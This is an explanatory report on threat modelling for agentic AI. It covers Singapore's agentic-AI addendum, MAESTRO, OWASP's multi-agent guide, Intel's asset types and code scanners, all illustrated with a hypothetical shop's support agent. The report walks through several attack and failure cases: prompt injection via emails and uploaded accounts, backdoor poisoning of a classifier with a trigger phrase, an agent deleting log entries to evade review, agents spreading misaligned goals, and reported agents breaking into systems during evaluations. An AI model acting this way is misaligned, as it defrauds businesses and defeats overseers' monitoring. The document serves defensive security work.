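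The mark must also persist after the run ends. If the system marks only the current run, the mark disappears when the case closes, but a note the summariser wrote from a hostile email remains. When staff later ask about the same customer, the planner reads the note in an unmarked run, and the refund tool works without approval. To prevent this, the system must store the mark with the note and restore it whenever the note enters a prompt. The same applies to the refund reasons in the order database and any other text the agent saves.

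### Singapore's addendum

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore combines this kind of tracing with a broader risk assessment. In October 2024, it published general guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide of practical measures. *Securing Agentic AI* is an addendum to both. All three documents are voluntary, and the agency intends them to be read together. According to *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025), Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced the draft at a conference in October 2025. Consultation ran from 22 October to 31 December, and the agency released the final version on 17 June 2026.

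The addendum is for "system owners", who may have bought or adapted an agent rather than built one. The agency asks them to identify risks from what the agent can do, for example by mapping its workflow and looking for points an attacker could exploit. It then offers controls for each stage of the system's life, from development onwards.

The analysis begins with the baseline components that agents share, such as a model and its tools, and then adds capabilities, which vary between agents. The agency draws on a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, that sorts capabilities into three groups. Cognitive capabilities include planning and reasoning. Interaction capabilities are ways of dealing with the outside world, such as searching the internet, sending official messages or making business transactions. Operational capabilities include running code, handling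 files and managing computer systems.

Sorting by capability distinguishes components that a list of types treats alike. The shop's article search and refund tool are both of the type "tool", so an analyst who looks up that type gets the same entries for each, but only the refund tool can carry out business transactions. Sorting by capability also helps when a system changes. If a developer gives the planner a tool that runs code, the agent gains an operational capability, and the owner can look up the risks of running code without repeating the whole analysis.

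The capability groups describe what an agent can do, while NVIDIA's levels describe how freely it can combine those abilities. An owner needs both, for the same reason NVIDIA gives for separating tools from data flows.

The work follows four steps, which the agency had already set out for AI systems in general:

1. Assess the security risks.
2. Decide which risks to address first, given their impact and the resources available.
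3. Choose controls and put them in place.
4. Evaluate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, and either reduce it further or accept it.

Like Shostack's four questions, these steps would suit almost any kind of risk. The workflow map and the taint rule, which treats everything downstream of untrusted data as untrusted, make the steps specific to agents. The owner applies this rule to the map before deployment to decide where controls belong, and to the running system afterwards.

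### Opening accounts for trade customers

One of the agency's case studies is automated client onboarding, in which a company checks new clients and opens accounts for them. The bicycle shop would need to do this on a small scale if it began selling to repair workshops on credit.

In this example, a workshop fills in an application form and uploads its annual accounts. One model, the document reader, extracts the figures. A second model, the planner, looks the company up in the official register, searches the web for news about it and proposes a credit limit. An account tool opens the account, and the reply tool sends a welcome message. The two models, the instructions and the tools are the baseline components. The relevant capabilities are internet search, official messages and business transactions. Business transactions deserve attention first because they commit the shop's money.

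Mapping the workflow shows four places where outsiders can put text. All four lead to the planner, so everything it produces is untrusted, as are the credit limit, the account and the welcome message. Only the credit policy, which staff write, is untainted. The owner would therefore learn almost nothing from a list of tainted parts. It is more useful to consider each source separately and ask what it could cause.

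| Untrusted source | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | A fraudster applies in the name of a real workshop | The shop posts a code to the address in the official register |
| Uploaded accounts | Hidden text tells the planner to grant the maximum credit | The document reader fills in fixed fields, and ordinary code calculates the limit |
| Web pages | An applicant plants praise, or a rival plants accusations | Search results go to staff and never to the planner |
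| Company register | A company's name contains an instruction | Ordinary code matches companies by number and keeps names out of the prompt |

Some of the text in the register comes from applicants, because companies choose their own names. The owner could easily overlook this and treat the whole register as trusted because it is an official source. Whether data is trustworthy depends on who can write to each field, so one source may contain both trusted and untrusted fields.

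With all four controls in place, the steps run in a fixed order and ordinary code sets the limit. This leaves the planner few choices, so the shop has turned a level 3 agent into something close to level 1. That is reasonable for a job in which every applicant goes through the same checks, though the job may not have needed an agent at all.

Forged accounts remain a residual risk, because the document reader would extract false figures as accurately as true ones. Suppose the shop limits each new account to 500 dollars of credit and opens at most ten a month without human review. Fraudsters could then take up to 5,000 dollars a month, however good their forgeries. The owner can accept that risk, lower the limit or have someone telephone each applicant. A clerk who opened accounts by hand would face the same forgeries, so not all of this risk comes from the AI.

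After deployment, the taint rule can also help the owner trace the effects of a bad source, which a diagram can't do. Suppose that in the first months, before the owner kept web pages away from the planner, the agent had relied on a site of workshop reviews that turned out to be fake. If the system had recorded which sources each run read, the owner could review only the accounts downstream of that site. Without those records, the owner would have to review every account opened since the agent started.

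The agency's other case studies apply the addendum at different levels of autonomy, to app development with coding assistants and to automated fraud detection. Coding assistants read documentation and software written by strangers and may also run code, so untrusted text can reach a powerful tool in very few steps. In fraud detection, some of the data come from the fraudsters, who usually want the system to do nothing and let a payment through. Requiring approval before sensitive actions doesn't prevent this, because the harm occurs when the agent fails to propose stopping the payment. An analyst has to treat "no alarm" as a sensitive output and ask who can influence it.

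### What tracing requires, and where it fails

The consultation drew responses from companies that would have to follow the advice and from companies that sell products for doing so. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore submitted its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) the day before the deadline. CrowdStrike (2025), which sells security software, argued that several recommendations depend on detailed and timely records of what systems do. It named taint tracing, central enforcement of rules, continuous monitoring of agents' decisions and the design of alarms around known threats. It said these are much easier for an organisation that keeps records from its computers, user accounts, cloud services and applications in a single store, and asked the agency to recognise such stores explicitly.

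CrowdStrike has an obvious interest in this, since it also wanted the agency to encourage "platform approaches", but the technical point is sound. An owner can't trace a fake review site to the accounts it influenced if the search tool keeps no log, or if its log and the account log share no run number. A small shop can link its logs with one extra column in its database, without buying a platform.

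The agency gave the dates of the consultation and thanked the contributors when it announced the final version, but it did not list its changes. Readers have to compare the draft with the final text to find out which suggestions it adopted. A list of changes would have helped any owners who had already begun to apply the voluntary document in draft.

The agency acknowledges in the addendum that tracing may be impractical for services an organisation buys. If the shop rented its support agent from a vendor, the owner would know which emails went in and which replies and refunds came out. The owner couldn't see what the vendor's system retrieved in between, or whether it kept text from one customer's case for the next, so the diagram would have one shape instead of about a dozen.

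The owner can still apply the rule to the service as a whole, treating everything that comes out as untrusted if anything untrusted goes in. This is safe but crude, because it assumes that any customer's email may influence any other customer's refund. It also means the shop has to do the security work at the service's inputs and outputs, where it still has control. The shop can give the vendor a key that reads only one customer's orders at a time, and it can run the refund checks on its own server. It can also ask the vendor for a log of the sources behind each action, though a small shop may not get one.

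Taint tracing is less useful in a system with loops, even when the owner can see everything, because it marks nearly every part as tainted. To make the tracing distinguish between parts again, the owner has to change the design by moving sensitive tools out of the loop, replacing free text with fixed fields, or starting a fresh prompt for each task so that old text doesn't carry over.

This makes taint tracing more useful for comparing designs than for judging a finished one. The support agent with refunds inside the loop and the version with a refund form look much the same to a customer, and both contain a planner that reads strangers' emails. The diagram shows that an email can reach the refund tool through the planner only in the first design. An owner can draw both diagrams in an afternoon and choose between the designs before building either.

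## Systems of several agents: the MAESTRO layers and the OWASP guide

Two entries in OWASP's agentic list didn't apply to the shop because they need a second agent. Suppose the owner now adds a purchasing agent that watches the stock and orders parts from a wholesaler, whose own agent takes the orders. The support agent can ask the purchasing agent to send a customer a new chain, so one complaint may involve three agents and two companies.

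MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, is a threat-modelling method for systems of several agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, published it on its blog in February 2025. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, reviews six older methods, including STRIDE, and finds that they don't deal well with agents that interact, for example by colluding or exploiting each other's weaknesses. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that pass between layers.

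### Seven layers

| Layer | What belongs in it | One threat that Huang lists | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The trained models | A hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour | Planner, summariser, embedding model |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, retrieval and other stored data | Tampering with stored data | Help articles, order database, customer notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that builds and runs agents | Malicious code in a library | Prompt builder, tool code |
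| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, networks and cloud services | An intruder who moves from one server to the next | Web server, mail server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | False monitoring data that hides an incident | Logs, staff checks |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls, legal duties and AI security tools | Inputs that get past an AI security tool | Login, injection classifier |
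| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, other agents and outside services | A hostile agent that poses as a legitimate one | Customers, the wholesaler's agent |

Huang draws layer 6 as a vertical strip through all the others, since every layer needs its own controls.

The MAESTRO layers include parts that the shop's diagram left out, such as logs, servers and password stores. The analyst drew only the fifteen parts that handle customers' text and the refunds. An attacker who can alter the log can hide almost anything else, so having to fill in a row for layer 5, which covers logging, is useful even with a single agent.

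Huang lists five threats between layers: supply chain attacks, movement from one compromised part to another, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread from agent to agent. In his example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and gains access to a running agent. They then plant false data in the agent's store in layer 2, which corrupts the model in layer 1 at its next update. A reviewer who looked at only one layer would see only one of these steps.

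### Ten phases and their outputs

Huang describes the threat modeling process in six steps, with a sentence or two on each. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* expands these steps into ten phases and specifies what each must produce. It is part of a public playbook based on the MAESTRO layers and a later OWASP guide.

| Phase | What the analyst does | Required output |
|---|---|---|
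| 1. Business context | Finds out what the system is for, which laws apply and how much risk is acceptable | A context document with ratings for criticality and data sensitivity |
| 2. Architecture | Assigns every component to a layer and draws the data flows | An inventory by layer, diagrams of flows and boundaries, a list of critical paths |
| 3. Threat actors | Considers who might attack, including compromised agents | A ranked catalogue of attackers, with their abilities, motives and targets |
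| 4. Trust boundaries | Groups components into zones and checks the controls at each crossing | A map of zones, a list of crossings, and a strength rating for each boundary |
| 5. Asset flows | Follows valuable data from creation to deletion | An inventory of assets, maps of their life cycles, a list of points of exposure |
| 6. Threat identification | Searches each layer, then the connections between layers | A register of threats with severity and likelihood, plus any attack chains |
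| 7. Mitigation planning | Chooses controls for each threat | A register of controls linked to threats, and a ranked list of work |
| 8. Code validation | Looks for each control in the source code | A finding for each control, with references to the code |
| 9. Residual risk | Assesses what remains | A register that gives each remaining risk an owner and a review date |
| 10. Documentation | Assembles and archives the results | The full threat model, a repair schedule and a one-page summary |

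Phases 3, 4 and 5 can run in parallel, but the analyst needs the zones from phase 4 to finish phase 5. The later phases follow in strict order.

In phase 7, every high or critical threat needs at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it. The playbook ranks the work by severity × likelihood × implementation gap, divided by cost, where the gap is how much of the control is still missing. With made-up scores, a moderate threat (2 × 3 × 3) that costs 1 to fix scores 18, while a critical threat (4 × 3 × 3) that costs 3 scores 12. But the playbook also gives the highest priority to severe threats without any controls, so the shop's owner should deal with those first and use the formula to order the rest.

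Phase 8 addresses Shostack's warning that the model is not the code. If a vendor won't show its code, the analyst skips the phase and treats every control as merely planned, unless the vendor supplies an audit report or similar evidence. Without such evidence, the shop's owner couldn't count a rented agent's promised refund limit as a working control.

The *Quick Reference* in the Agentic Threat Modeling playbook estimates two to five days for a full analysis, one or two days for a standard one and two to four hours for a lightweight one. The standard analysis covers the same phases as the full one in less depth. A system that handles confidential data needs the full analysis, so a shop whose agent handles home addresses should allow up to five days. Having several agents raises the required analysis only from lightweight to standard, and only if the system is internal, supervised, not critical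 and free of confidential data.

Agentic Threat Modeling's *Quickstart* fits a minimal version into half an hour. The analyst spends five minutes each on the business, the layers and the boundaries, ten on threats and five on controls. In the ten minutes for threats, the analyst has to go through a list of 27 and write up 10 to 15 of them, each with an attacker, a path, an impact and a severity. That leaves less than a minute per threat, which is enough time to name a refund tool but not to work out how an email could reach it.

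### The process for a single agent

Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* keeps all seven layers, because even a lone agent deals with users and outside services. The analyst can skip threats that need a second agent, such as poisoned messages between agents, collusion and conflicting copies of shared data. Listing the likely attackers takes 15 to 30 minutes instead of one to two hours. Only five boundaries remain, between the agent and its users, tools, data, outside services and infrastructure. The analyst pays more attention to the tools, the permissions and the model, whose answers no other agent checks.

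Conflicting data can still cause errors when one agent handles several requests at once. The shop's refund tool checks that total refunds for an order don't exceed its price. If a customer sends two emails about the same 38-dollar chain and two runs of the agent check at the same moment, both find no earlier refund and both pay. To prevent this, the refund tool has to lock the order until it has finished checking and paying.

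The shortened process leaves out too much. It focuses the search on layers 1, 3, 4 and 6, but the loop that worried the shop most runs through the customer notes in layer 2. It also keeps only four of the playbook's seven cross-layer attack patterns. One of those it drops is an agent deleting log entries to hide a fraud, a threat that OWASP identified in a single-agent system.

### Two threats to an expense agent

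That system appears in OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025), which applies OWASP's earlier catalogue of agentic threats to systems of several agents. The guide works through three examples: an agent that handles expense claims, the ElizaOS framework for agents that trade on blockchains, and MCP. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* describes these examples as plausible scenarios, not real incidents.

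The expense agent looks up company policy in a searchable store and then approves or rejects each claim with a tool. A member of staff checks a sample of its decisions. The policy requires a receipt for anything over 25 dollars. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* traces how the agent could come to ignore that policy without any attacker:

1. In layer 1, the model invents a rule, complete with a section number, that expenses under 1,000 dollars need no receipt.
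2. In layer 2, the system saves this text in a memory that feeds the policy search. When a later claim raises the question of receipts, the search returns the invented rule because its wording is close to the query. Nothing marks it as the model's own text.
3. In layer 3, an employee claims 950 dollars without a receipt. The agent finds the rule, concludes that the claim complies and pays it, because claims of this size don't need a person's approval.

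Separate reviews of the layers would miss this. A reviewer of layer 1 would note that models sometimes invent things, and a reviewer of layer 2 would protect the store from outsiders. A reviewer of layer 3 would find nothing wrong, because the agent calls the right tool with valid values.

The model might state the true policy 99 times out of 100, which makes the error hard to find by testing. But once the system has saved the invented rule, it can retrieve that rule for every similar claim. Taint tracing would miss the cause, since no untrusted person wrote the rule, but an analyst looking for loops would find it, because the model's output returns as its input. If the system kept the model's reasoning out of the policy store, the rule would disappear with the conversation. A line of ordinary code that rejects large claims without receipts would stop the payment in either case.

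The log-deletion threat does need an attacker. The playbook gives only an outline, in which a compromised agent deletes selected entries, stays within normal limits and so gets past the security controls. With the expense agent, it could happen as follows:

1. In layer 3, an attacker takes over the agent's account with a password that a developer left in a code repository, which is another weakness on the playbook's list for this agent. The attacker approves ten false claims, each below the limit for human approval.
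2. In layer 5, the attacker deletes the log entries for those ten claims and leaves the others, so that the log looks normal.
3. In layer 6, the automatic controls find no payment above the limit, and the member of staff draws the usual sample from the log.

Suppose the company paid 400 claims that month, including the false ones, and the member of staff checks 20. With a complete log, the sample would include at least one false claim about 40% of the time. With the false claims deleted from the log, the chance is zero. The company can prevent this by letting the agent's account add log entries but not delete them. It can also compare the log with the bank statement, which would show 400 payments against 390 entries.

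### Messages between agents

Each message from one agent to another is an arrow on the diagram, and in the playbook each channel between agents is a crossing that needs its own controls. If every agent can message every other, n agents have n(n − 1) one-way channels, or 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) applies the layers to agents that use A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's protocol for messages between agents.

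Huang lists interception and impersonation as the main threats to these channels and recommends mutual authentication, in which each agent proves its identity to the other. This stops a stranger from posing as the shop's support agent. It doesn't help if a hostile email has misled the real support agent, because a request for a 900-dollar wheel then comes from the right sender and arrives unaltered. So the purchasing agent must not trust a message more than the least trusted text its sender has read. If the message has fixed fields for the order and the item, ordinary code can refuse to send a wheel to someone who bought a chain.

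SAS's *Threat modeling for agentic systems* (2025) recommends representing goals and instructions in a threat model much like data flows, because an agent with a misaligned goal can influence another to adopt it. Suppose the support agent finds that customers complain less when parts arrive the next day, and starts to mark every request as urgent. The purchasing agent then pays for express delivery of 38-dollar chains all month, although nobody has forged a message or exceeded a permission. A monthly cap on express delivery would limit the cost even before anyone worked out the cause.

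### Delegated authority

When the support agent hands a job to the purchasing agent, the customer's login no longer limits what happens, because the purchasing agent orders from the wholesaler through the shop's own account. The wholesaler trusts that account, so a customer who could only ask for help can now cause purchases. This is the confused deputy problem again, this time with a second agent involved. In phase 8, Agentic Threat Modeling has analysts look for places in the code where an agent drops the user's identity and continues under a service account, an account that belongs to a program.

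One cautious rule would allow only actions that everyone involved in a request has the right to take. For the shop, that would rule out all replacements, since no customer may order from the wholesaler. The owner could instead have ordinary code check the complaint against the order and issue a narrow permission. The permission might cover one replacement chain for one order, at a price of up to 38 dollars, work only once and expire the next day. The purchasing agent's ordering tool would reject anything beyond it, regardless of the support agent's message.

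Delegation also makes decisions harder to reconstruct. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Overview* warns that tracing which agent contributed which step becomes extremely difficult, and that each agent may bring its own passwords and keys to manage. If every agent records the shop's permission number, the owner could use it to link entries across the logs. The owner can require the shop's two agents to record it but can only ask the wholesaler to do the same.

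### Loops through other people's systems

A loop may run through systems that no single analyst can inspect. In one of the ElizaOS scenarios, several agents respond independently to the same market signals and accidentally crash a price. This could happen to the shop on a smaller scale if its pricing agent always set the price of a chain 5% below a competitor's and the competitor's agent did the same. After 20 changes, a 38-dollar chain would cost 38 × 0.95^20 ≈ 13.60 dollars.

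The loop between the two agents runs through prices on public websites, without any messages between them. On the shop's diagram, the competitor's website is a source and the shop's website is an output, with no arrow between them. The analyst can find such loops by adding an arrow from each published output to every outside source that might react to it. The analyst can treat the wholesaler's agent like a rented one, as a single tainted part.

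The extra arrows produce false alarms, but the control is often easy to add. A minimum price set in ordinary code stops the price war at a level the owner has chosen. For the blockchain agents, Agentic Threat Modeling recommends hard spending limits and automatic cut-offs, because hardly anything can undo a transaction. None of the playbook's ten phases includes a general search for loops, even though its invented expense rule is a loop.

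### One component, several layers

The boundaries between layers are less clear than they look in the table. The shop's injection classifier belongs in layer 6 as a security tool and in layer 1 as a trained model. Tools are even harder to place. Huang's original article puts tool misuse in layer 7, the playbook puts it in layer 3, and *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) puts tools in layer 3 in some passages and in layer 4 in others. An analyst reading someone else's record could easily look for the refund tool in a different layer and conclude that it had been forgotten.

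*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, describes a similar difficulty with STRIDE. An agent can be running code, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and it may be a trusted insider for one process and a potential attacker for another. Bishop Fox presents MAESTRO as a response to this, but the difficulty remains because a component can span several of the seven layers. The playbook gives each component a primary layer and lists separately those that span several. This works if the analyst checks the threats for every layer a component spans, so that the classifier gets the checks for both a model and a security tool.

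Sorting parts by layer can also hide an attack that uses several parts. Schneider objects in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that traditional threat modelling treats attacks as isolated events, while attackers build each step on the last. The theft of a customer's address from the shop combined the order lookup with the reply tool, both in layer 3. A reviewer of that layer might approve each tool separately, and a colleague looking for threats between layers might not consider two tools in the same layer.

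Huang himself argues against reviewing the layers only one by one, because the threats arise between them. His *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (2026) covers incidents, disclosed by the two companies in July 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. In Anthropic's case, separate audits would have found a misconfigured container and a false statement in a prompt, and both would have looked minor. Huang finds that both companies' incidents involved all seven layers, but he blames faulty operations for one and the models' pursuit of a goal for the other. An analyst therefore can't infer the cause of an incident from the layers involved.

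His remedy is the separate search between layers, for which the playbook supplies seven patterns. Five of them involve exactly three layers, out of 35 possible combinations of three. Many of the other combinations may be harmless, but a list of known patterns can't show which, so the playbook also has the analyst trace data from layer to layer. Doing this thoroughly yields the same kind of graph that produced the shop's ten flagged flows, with a layer number on each part. The numbers help the analyst notice missing parts, such as the log, but finding the attacks requires following the arrows.

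### Changes in 2026

Huang's original six steps ended with implementation and monitoring, but he said little about how to do either. Leath and Huang, who call the growing gap between a system and its threat model "the real enemy", recommend analysing every proposed code change, showing the developer only the threats it adds, and blocking changes that introduce critical ones. They have built the layers into a code scanner, which so far covers mainly layers 1 to 3 because the others require information from the running system. They report, without giving figures, that developers add more safeguards when they see the results on every change.

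The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the original seven layers to ten, in three groups. Governance, safety, monitoring and identity management now apply across the other layers, which suits the expense agent, whose log recorded what happened in other layers. Its underlying architecture, also from the Cloud Security Alliance, assigns layers 1 to 3 to infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 to agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 to governance and accountability. Huang still used the original seven layers in August. An analyst who writes "layer 4" in a record should therefore add the version, because layer 4 covered servers and networks in 2025 and is part of the agency group in the new draft.

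## Automating the analysis: Intel's asset types and inventories drawn from code

The shop's diagram had fifteen parts and 24 arrows, and an analyst could draw it in an afternoon. Keeping it correct is harder, because a developer can sometimes give an agent another tool with one line of code. Leath and Huang mention other small changes with similar effects, such as rewording the instructions, adding a plug-in or switching on a new kind of memory. If an agent changes every week, an analysis that takes five days is out of date by the time it is finished. Software can do some of this work, either by comparing a system with known attacks or by reading the code to identify what the system contains.

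### Intel's eight asset types

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of the chip maker Intel, starts from assets, meaning things that need protection because they are valuable or lead to something valuable. It distinguishes eight types of AI asset.

| Asset type | What it includes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Users' text, earlier conversation, retrieved material, tool descriptions and results | Everything the prompt builder joins together |
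| Outputs | Answers, error messages, tool calls | Replies, refund requests, the summariser's notes |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, reasons, sources | The injection classifier's score |
| Dataset | Data for training, testing or retrieval, with labels and records of origin | Help articles |
| Model parameters | Learned numbers (weights), values computed during a run, updates | The insides of the four models |
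| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules for what counts as acceptable performance | "At most one honest email in 100 goes to staff" |
| Validation or monitoring results | Performance reports, analyses of errors | A list of test injections that got past the classifier |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, its data and its training | The rule that selects emails for training the classifier |

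The validation results are easy to overlook. An attacker with a list of injections that got past the classifier would know what to send, but the shop's diagram didn't include such a list.

Security analysts usually ask whether an attacker could read an asset, change it or make it unavailable. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide reading and changing into four capabilities each, and count making the asset unavailable as a ninth. An attacker may read the whole asset, read part of it, infer something about it from its effects, or only observe when the system uses it. An attacker may also change the asset freely, change it within limits, influence it through a related asset, or contribute to it, which means adding data without being able to read the rest.

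Controlling one component usually gives someone a weaker capability over the whole. A stranger who emails the shop controls every word of the email but can't read the rest of the prompt, so they can only contribute to the prompt, which is enough for prompt injection.

### From a vulnerability to an attack

Analysts who use a catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS often pick a known attack and check whether each of its steps could succeed somewhere in the product. They have to go through the product again when somebody publishes a new attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start from the assets instead. For each vulnerability, the analyst records which capability it would give an attacker over which asset. These pairs form the "adversary footprint". A separate knowledge base lists the weakest capabilities that each known attack needs, and an analysis engine compares the footprint with that list.

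Let F be the footprint and R the set of (asset, capability) pairs that an attack requires. The attack is in scope if, for every pair (a, c) in R, F contains a pair (a, d) where d is c or a capability that implies c. For example, someone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also make limited ones.

Suppose the shop starts retraining its injection classifier every month and treats each email that staff didn't report as an example of harmless text. This is a vulnerability because anyone who has the shop's email address can add to the training data. The analyst enters this access in the footprint as (training dataset, contribute). Strangers also control the text of their own emails, so the analyst adds (inputs, make arbitrary changes).

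The knowledge base has an entry for backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to treat a hidden signal as a sign that something is harmless. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an image filter that learns to accept offensive adverts if they contain a faint pattern. The attack requires (training dataset, contribute), to teach the model the signal, and (inputs, make limited changes), to use it. The shop's footprint satisfies both requirements, so the engine puts the attack in scope and names the vulnerabilities that allow it. A stranger could end dozens of friendly emails with the same odd phrase, wait for the retraining and then put the phrase in a hostile email. If the owner trained the classifier only on emails that staff had written, the first requirement would not be met, and the engine would list the attack as out of scope and give the reason.

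This arrangement lets people contribute without knowing the whole field. A hardware engineer may know that disturbing a chip can briefly alter a model's weights, but not know what an attacker would gain from that. The engineer records the capability, and the knowledge base supplies the attack, in this case making the model misjudge an input.

The published matching procedure can raise false alarms because it checks each requirement against the whole footprint. Suppose a stranger could contribute to the embedding model's training data, and only an employee could alter what the classifier reads. The engine could then report a backdoor that neither could carry out alone and that would involve two different models. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise considering each kind of adversary separately, so an analyst can avoid the problem by keeping a separate footprint for each combination of attacker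 and model.

They report no test of the engine, and they were still building its knowledge base when they published. Their case studies also list "execute" as a capability, although it isn't one of the nine, so an engine that matches exact terms couldn't use that entry.

### Stating assumptions about a bought-in model

The shop's owner can't search the vendor's computers for vulnerabilities, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask for assumptions, in the same form as the rest of the footprint. The owner lists the capabilities an attacker may have gained over the model before the shop bought it, and justifies each limit on them. The entries for the planner might look like this.

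| Assumption | Justification | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders may have contributed to the training data | The vendor collects text from public websites | A backdoor is in scope, because outsiders also write the planner's inputs |
| Outsiders can infer some of the training data | Models memorise parts of it and may repeat them | Leaks of memorised text are in scope |
| Outsiders have not changed the weights | A large company trains the model and runs it on its own servers | Attacks that need an altered copy of the model are out of scope |

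The earlier advice was to record the model's version and the vendor's answers. Here those answers become entries the engine can compare with attacks. The owner can reuse them for a second product built on the same model, after checking that the reasons still hold.

The reasons may be weak, though. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept the producer's reputation, records of the model's origin, and wide use and study of the model. Wide use is poor evidence against a backdoor, since millions of people can use a model without ever typing the signal that triggers it. NCC Group's method doesn't need such evidence because it assumes that the planner is hostile. An owner who has limited the tools on that assumption needs the table mainly to decide what to ask the vendor.

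### Finding the parts and their connections

Intel's engine compares lists, but a person still has to supply the footprint, and their knowledge of the system may be out of date. A program that reads the source code can find the system's current parts. But ordinary code analysers miss many of the connections between those parts, because the framework (the ready-made library that runs the agents) makes the connections.

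*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that has two agents, one that searches the web and one that sends email. The developer puts the email tool's name in a list when creating the second agent, and names that agent as one the first can hand work to, but never writes code that calls the tool directly. AgentFlow uses rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks to draw a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules.

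Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 100 programs alongside three tools that produce a "bill of materials", an inventory of what a product contains.

| Tool | Parts listed | Links listed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusera | 3,615 | None |
| Drako | 971 | 107, none between an agent and its own parts |
| Cisco | 141 | 22, nearly all between an agent and its model |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 1,008 |

Trusera's inventory is the longest, but most of its entries are models and software packages. AgentFlow failed on two of the programs. These counts measure how much each tool reports, not how much of it is correct. The links between components are still important. Using an inventory without them, the shop's owner could identify the planner and the refund tool as components, but couldn't see that the planner can call the refund tool, and so couldn't work out which flows cross a privilege boundary.

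A list of dangerous operations is of little use unless it also shows where each operation's arguments come from and what protections surround it, because the same command may be safe in one tool and dangerous in another. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes a scan of 67 collections of agent code that found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 65 of them, an average of about 367 each. At five minutes per operation, an analyst would need about 31 hours to review each of those 65 collections.

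### A scanner that looks for agents

TITO (Threat In and Threat Out) extends this kind of code scanning to AI agents. It looks for calls to a language model, lists of tools, agent loops, memory and channels between agents, and assigns them to MAESTRO's layers. Where an ordinary scanner warns that a line of code runs a system command, TITO can also report that a language model chooses the command and that untrusted text can reach that model.

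Leath and Huang describe a scan of a sample agent that can run commands, use files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. In the most useful finding, a user's message goes to the model, the model's answer goes to the tools without any permission check, and the agent saves the conversation, so an injection can affect later ones.

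Leath created TITO and Huang created MAESTRO, so they are describing their own work. They don't report how many threats TITO missed, how many of its warnings were false, or how another scanner would have done on the same code. They also say that every agent with tools has critical findings. That may be true, but a rating that every such agent receives can't help an owner choose between two designs. AgentFlow reported routes from a prompt to a sensitive tool in only 238 of 5,399 programs (4.4%). The two tools apply different criteria, and many of those programs may have no sensitive tool, so neither result disproves the other. But an owner can't assume that "critical" means the same thing in both.

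TITO's one critical finding in the sample agent was that the program sent its OpenAI key, which works like a password, to an outside address in a web request. Leath and Huang don't name the address. If it belonged to OpenAI, the request was a normal login. A scanner needs information about the request's purpose to distinguish that from a leak.

### How ACaM records what each part can do

In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) try to supply that knowledge with a language model while limiting what the model can decide. They are concerned that a planner chooses a tool by its description, but the tool's code determines what happens. They cite research that found that description and code didn't match in 10% to 13% of cases among tools offered through MCP.

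In one example, a tool fetches news and keeps its access key in a store that all the tools share. Another tool saves the user's preferences by sending the whole store to a preferences server. Each tool looks harmless, but together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it.

ACaM begins by drawing a graph of components and conduits. The components are the agent's control loop, its tools, helper code and the language model. Conduits are the channels through which data enters or leaves a function, such as files, network calls and shared variables. Fixed rules identify most of the conduits, and a language model reviews the list and adds others. Each conduit then gets a label. In the example, the key is "secret", the shared store is "internal" and the network calls are "public" because an attacker could reach them.

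The second stage attaches the same 19 core properties to every component.

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Data access (9) | Reads secrets; writes secrets; reads shared state; writes shared state; reads files; writes files; reads a database or similar store; writes to one; uses cryptography |
| External reach (4) | Contacts outside systems; receives outside input; starts other programs; runs generated code |
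| Propagation (4) | Passes a secret to another component; returns a secret to its caller; may send a secret outside; overall label of its output |
| Effect on the model (2) | Behaves differently depending on privileges; lets untrusted outside data into the agent's memory |

Each property except the output label ends up as "yes", "no" or "unknown". A language model also looks at the whole agent and proposes extra properties, such as "a secret passes between these two tools through the shared store". These proposals are unconfirmed, and the later stages have to check them.

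In the third stage, ordinary code traces data through each component, analysing whatever writes to a conduit before whatever reads from it. It keeps one mark for secrets on their way out and another for outsiders' text on its way in. The shop's taint calculation had only the mark for outsiders' text. Two marks are needed because text that combines a stranger's email with a password is both secret and influenced by the stranger, and a single scale from public to secret would show only that it is secret. In the example, the trace finds the key in the shared store, so the store's label rises from "internal" to "secret".

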